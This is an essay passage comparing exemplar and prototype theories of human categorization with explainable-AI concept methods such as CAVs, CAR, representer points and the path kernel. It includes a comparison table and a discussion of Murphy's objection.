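An exemplar model must retain individual instances. A superposition need not do this, because different terms can have the same sum, as 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 do. Domingos notes that the storage a network needs and the time it takes to match a new item don't depend on the number of training examples. That is useful for engineering, but psychologists usually associate this efficiency with summaries. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, lists storage requirements among the disadvantages of exemplar representations.

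A model must also use local similarity to make the predictions that distinguish exemplar theory. Goldstone and colleagues explain that exemplar models give extra weight to close matches. MINERVA 2, a memory model from the 1980s, does this by cubing each similarity before adding. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.729 and 0.027, so the closer example counts 27 times as much as the other instead of three times.

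The path kernel is not local in this sense. For a linear model it reduces to the dot product, which can grow with distance. Domingos observes that the peaks of a sine wave are close together in the space of gradients, however far apart they are as inputs. He also suggests that the theorem explains why networks often do badly on items far from their training data, but the sum alone doesn't imply this, because the result depends on how the kernel behaves far from the examples.

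A psychological exemplar model also makes a claim about process. Goldstone and colleagues argue that experiments can only test a representation together with the process that uses it. In the random-walk version of the GCM, for example, a person retrieves exemplars until one category leads by three. If each retrieval favours A with a probability of 0.73, the person needs about 5.9 retrievals on average. If the probability is 0.5, they need 9 and should respond more slowly. A program that calculates the same response probabilities from a formula doesn't predict people's response times.

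The table compares the methods on these points. For the mean-replacement test, each method refits any weights that it learns from the examples.

| Method | What it keeps | Similarity function | Example weights | Attention weights | Mean-replacement test | Classification modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context model | All examples | Product over features | Equal | Part of the mismatch parameters | Output changes | Participants' |
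| GCM | All examples | Exponential or Gaussian | Equal | Fitted to responses | Changes, but hardly at a very low $c$ | Participants' |
| ALCOVE | All examples | Exponential or Gaussian | Learned | Learned | Changes | Participants' |
| CAV, difference of means | One direction | Dot product | Equal within each group | None | Never changes | User's |
| CAV, fitted classifier | One direction | Dot product | Learned | None | Can change | User's |
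| CAR | Support vectors | Gaussian | Learned | None | Changes, but hardly with a very broad kernel | User's |
| Twin system, case-based half | All training cases | Distance between contributions | Equal | From the network | Retrieved cases change | Network's |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | All training cases | Distance, with a cut-off | One vote per neighbour | None | Can change | Correct labels |
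| Representer points | Last-layer weights | Dot product | From the training losses | None | Can change | Network's |
| Path kernel | Network weights | Dot product of gradients | Vary with the new item | None | Can change | Network's |

For representer points and the path kernel, the table lists what the network needs to classify a new picture. To calculate the sums explicitly, an analyst also has to keep the training pictures and, for the path kernel, a record of how the weights changed during training.

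### Between one point and all of them

Zubek and Kuncheva would object to a sharp line here, since they hold that prototype and exemplar theories differ only in how many points represent a category. Several psychological models allow intermediate numbers, which supports their view. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes the Varying Abstraction Model, in which some exemplars merge while others stay separate. The five A cards in the 5-4 structure can be grouped in 52 ways and the four B cards in 15, which gives 780 possible representations. One is a pure exemplar model, one is a pure prototype model, and 778 lie in between.

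Merging is also psychologically plausible. Goldstone and colleagues note that someone who can't tell two similar Chihuahuas apart may store a blend of both. A person could therefore remember most dogs individually and a few as averages, without using two memory systems.

A prototype model can also come close to an exemplar model. The textbook chapter *Theories* describes the prototype as a weighted list of features rather than a single best example. For dogs, the list might give "short hair" a high weight and "long hair" a lower one, which no average dog could represent. Some theorists added combinations of features, such as "has claws and eats garbage", although 25 features already form 300 pairs and 2,300 triplets. With only four yes-or-no features, a person who knew how often every combination occurred could reconstruct the whole set of training cards, so this summary would contain the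 same information as the exemplars. A model that uses more than the mean may therefore still be a prototype model with a more detailed summary.

Models along the continuum differ in which points they keep as well as in how many. Zubek and Kuncheva compare Hart's condensing algorithm, which keeps items near the boundary, to the exemplar view, and Wilson's *error editing*, which deletes items that their neighbours misclassify, to the prototype view. In the earlier example with a stray A item at 6 among four B items, editing with three neighbours deletes only the stray. Condensing has to keep it, because the other stored items would misclassify it. A nearest-neighbour classifier then puts a new item at 6.1 in B after editing and in A after condensing.

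The kernel also affects a model's predictions, since a GCM with very low sensitivity behaves almost like a prototype model. Zubek and Kuncheva's view therefore describes well how the models are built, but the number of points alone doesn't determine what they predict.

### Murphy's objection

So far the dispute has been about classification. In *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, Murphy (2016) accepts that exemplars matter in some categorization judgments and in category-learning experiments. But he argues that no one has proposed an exemplar explanation for several important findings about concepts, and concludes that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts in a broad sense. He had made a similar case in *The Big Book of Concepts* (2002). According to Metapsychology's review of that book, he thought exemplar theory was less able to explain results on the basic level of categorization,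 induction and how infants learn concepts.

The same object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, and "chair" is the basic level in this hierarchy. Goldstone and colleagues describe Eleanor Rosch's finding that chairs share many more features with one another than pieces of furniture do, and almost as many as kitchen chairs do. The GCM can learn any of the three labels, but nothing in its formula makes "chair" special or implies that every chair is furniture. The formula takes a single item as its input, so answering a question about a whole category, such as "Are clocks furniture?", requires another rule for comparing sets of memories.

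*Induction* here means inferring that one thing has a property because another does. In an experiment by Susan Carey that Goldstone and colleagues report, children judged a toy monkey more similar to a human than a worm is, but when told that humans have spleens, they thought the worm was more likely than the toy monkey to have one. A sum of overall similarities predicts the opposite. An exemplar theorist could reply that the children shifted their attention to whether each thing was alive. That would give the right prediction, but the theorist would still have to explain how the children knew which feature mattered for spleens.

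Exemplar theory also has difficulty with some combined concepts. It explains well why people judge wooden spoons to be fairly large for spoons, although neither wooden things nor spoons are usually large, because people have seen wooden spoons and can remember their size. It has much more trouble with a phrase like "robin snake", which people may interpret as a snake that eats robins. Nobody has a memory of a robin snake, so some other process must work out how the two concepts fit together.

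### Replies from exemplar models

Some exemplar models do more than classify, and they meet part of Murphy's challenge, though they weren't designed in response to it. Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) showed that MINERVA 2 can produce a prototype when given only a category's name. The model stores a separate trace of each experience, and a cue activates each trace according to its similarity to the cue. If the cue "A" activated the five A cards of the 5-4 structure equally, the most common values in the combined result would be 1111, the unseen prototype. An exemplar memory can therefore produce what is typical of a category without storing a summary.

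Jones (2018) describes a small but growing group of models that apply the same idea to the meanings of words. These models store only episodes, and general meanings emerge at retrieval. This extends exemplar theory well beyond sorting shapes, though producing typical meanings is not the same as producing hierarchies or new combinations.

Background knowledge can enter an exemplar model too. Goldstone and colleagues describe a model by Evan Heit that stores the category members a person has seen, along with imagined ones consistent with what the person already knows. Someone meeting a cycling club for the first time might start with a few imagined, physically fit cyclists in memory. The model can explain why expectations affect categorization, but the imagined members come from knowledge that the exemplars don't explain.

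Murphy's charge also applies to other theories of concepts. Machery argues that no current theory of concepts explains all the known phenomena, and he includes prototype theories and those that treat concepts as miniature theories of the world. Murphy's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a model that classifies well as a complete theory of concepts, but it is not a reason to prefer prototypes.

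### Calling an example set a concept

The objection matters for explainable AI because the field often treats a user's example set as if it were the concept, which sounds like exemplar theory. Goldstone and colleagues describe an extreme version of that theory, in which a concept is just the set of examples a person has encountered. But even in this version, a person's concept of stripes would contain the striped things she remembers, not the 50 pictures she collected. Using the pictures to classify anything also requires a similarity function.

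The problems of hierarchy and combination also arise for example sets. Suppose a user collects one set for "striped" and another for "patterned", and fits a CAR to each. If 100 test pictures lie in the striped region and all of them are among the 400 in the patterned region, the overlap score is 100/400, or 0.25. The score is also 0.25 if each region contains 250 pictures and 100 pictures are in both. To show that stripes are a kind of pattern, the user needs the share of pictures in the striped region that are also in the patterned region, which is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

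Combining regions is less reliable. A photograph of a striped shirt with a plain triangular badge could lie in both the "striped" region and the "triangle" region without containing a striped triangle. The two example sets don't show whether the stripes and the triangle belong to the same object. A user interested in striped triangles needs examples of them, and comparison pictures that contain stripes and triangles separately.

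The 50 pictures can still be useful for studying the zebra classifier. They can support the claim that the network's activations separate them from the comparison pictures, and a TCAV score can support the further claim that moving in the resulting direction tends to raise the zebra score. Saying that the network "has the concept of stripes" suggests much more, including that it can tell which object the stripes are on.
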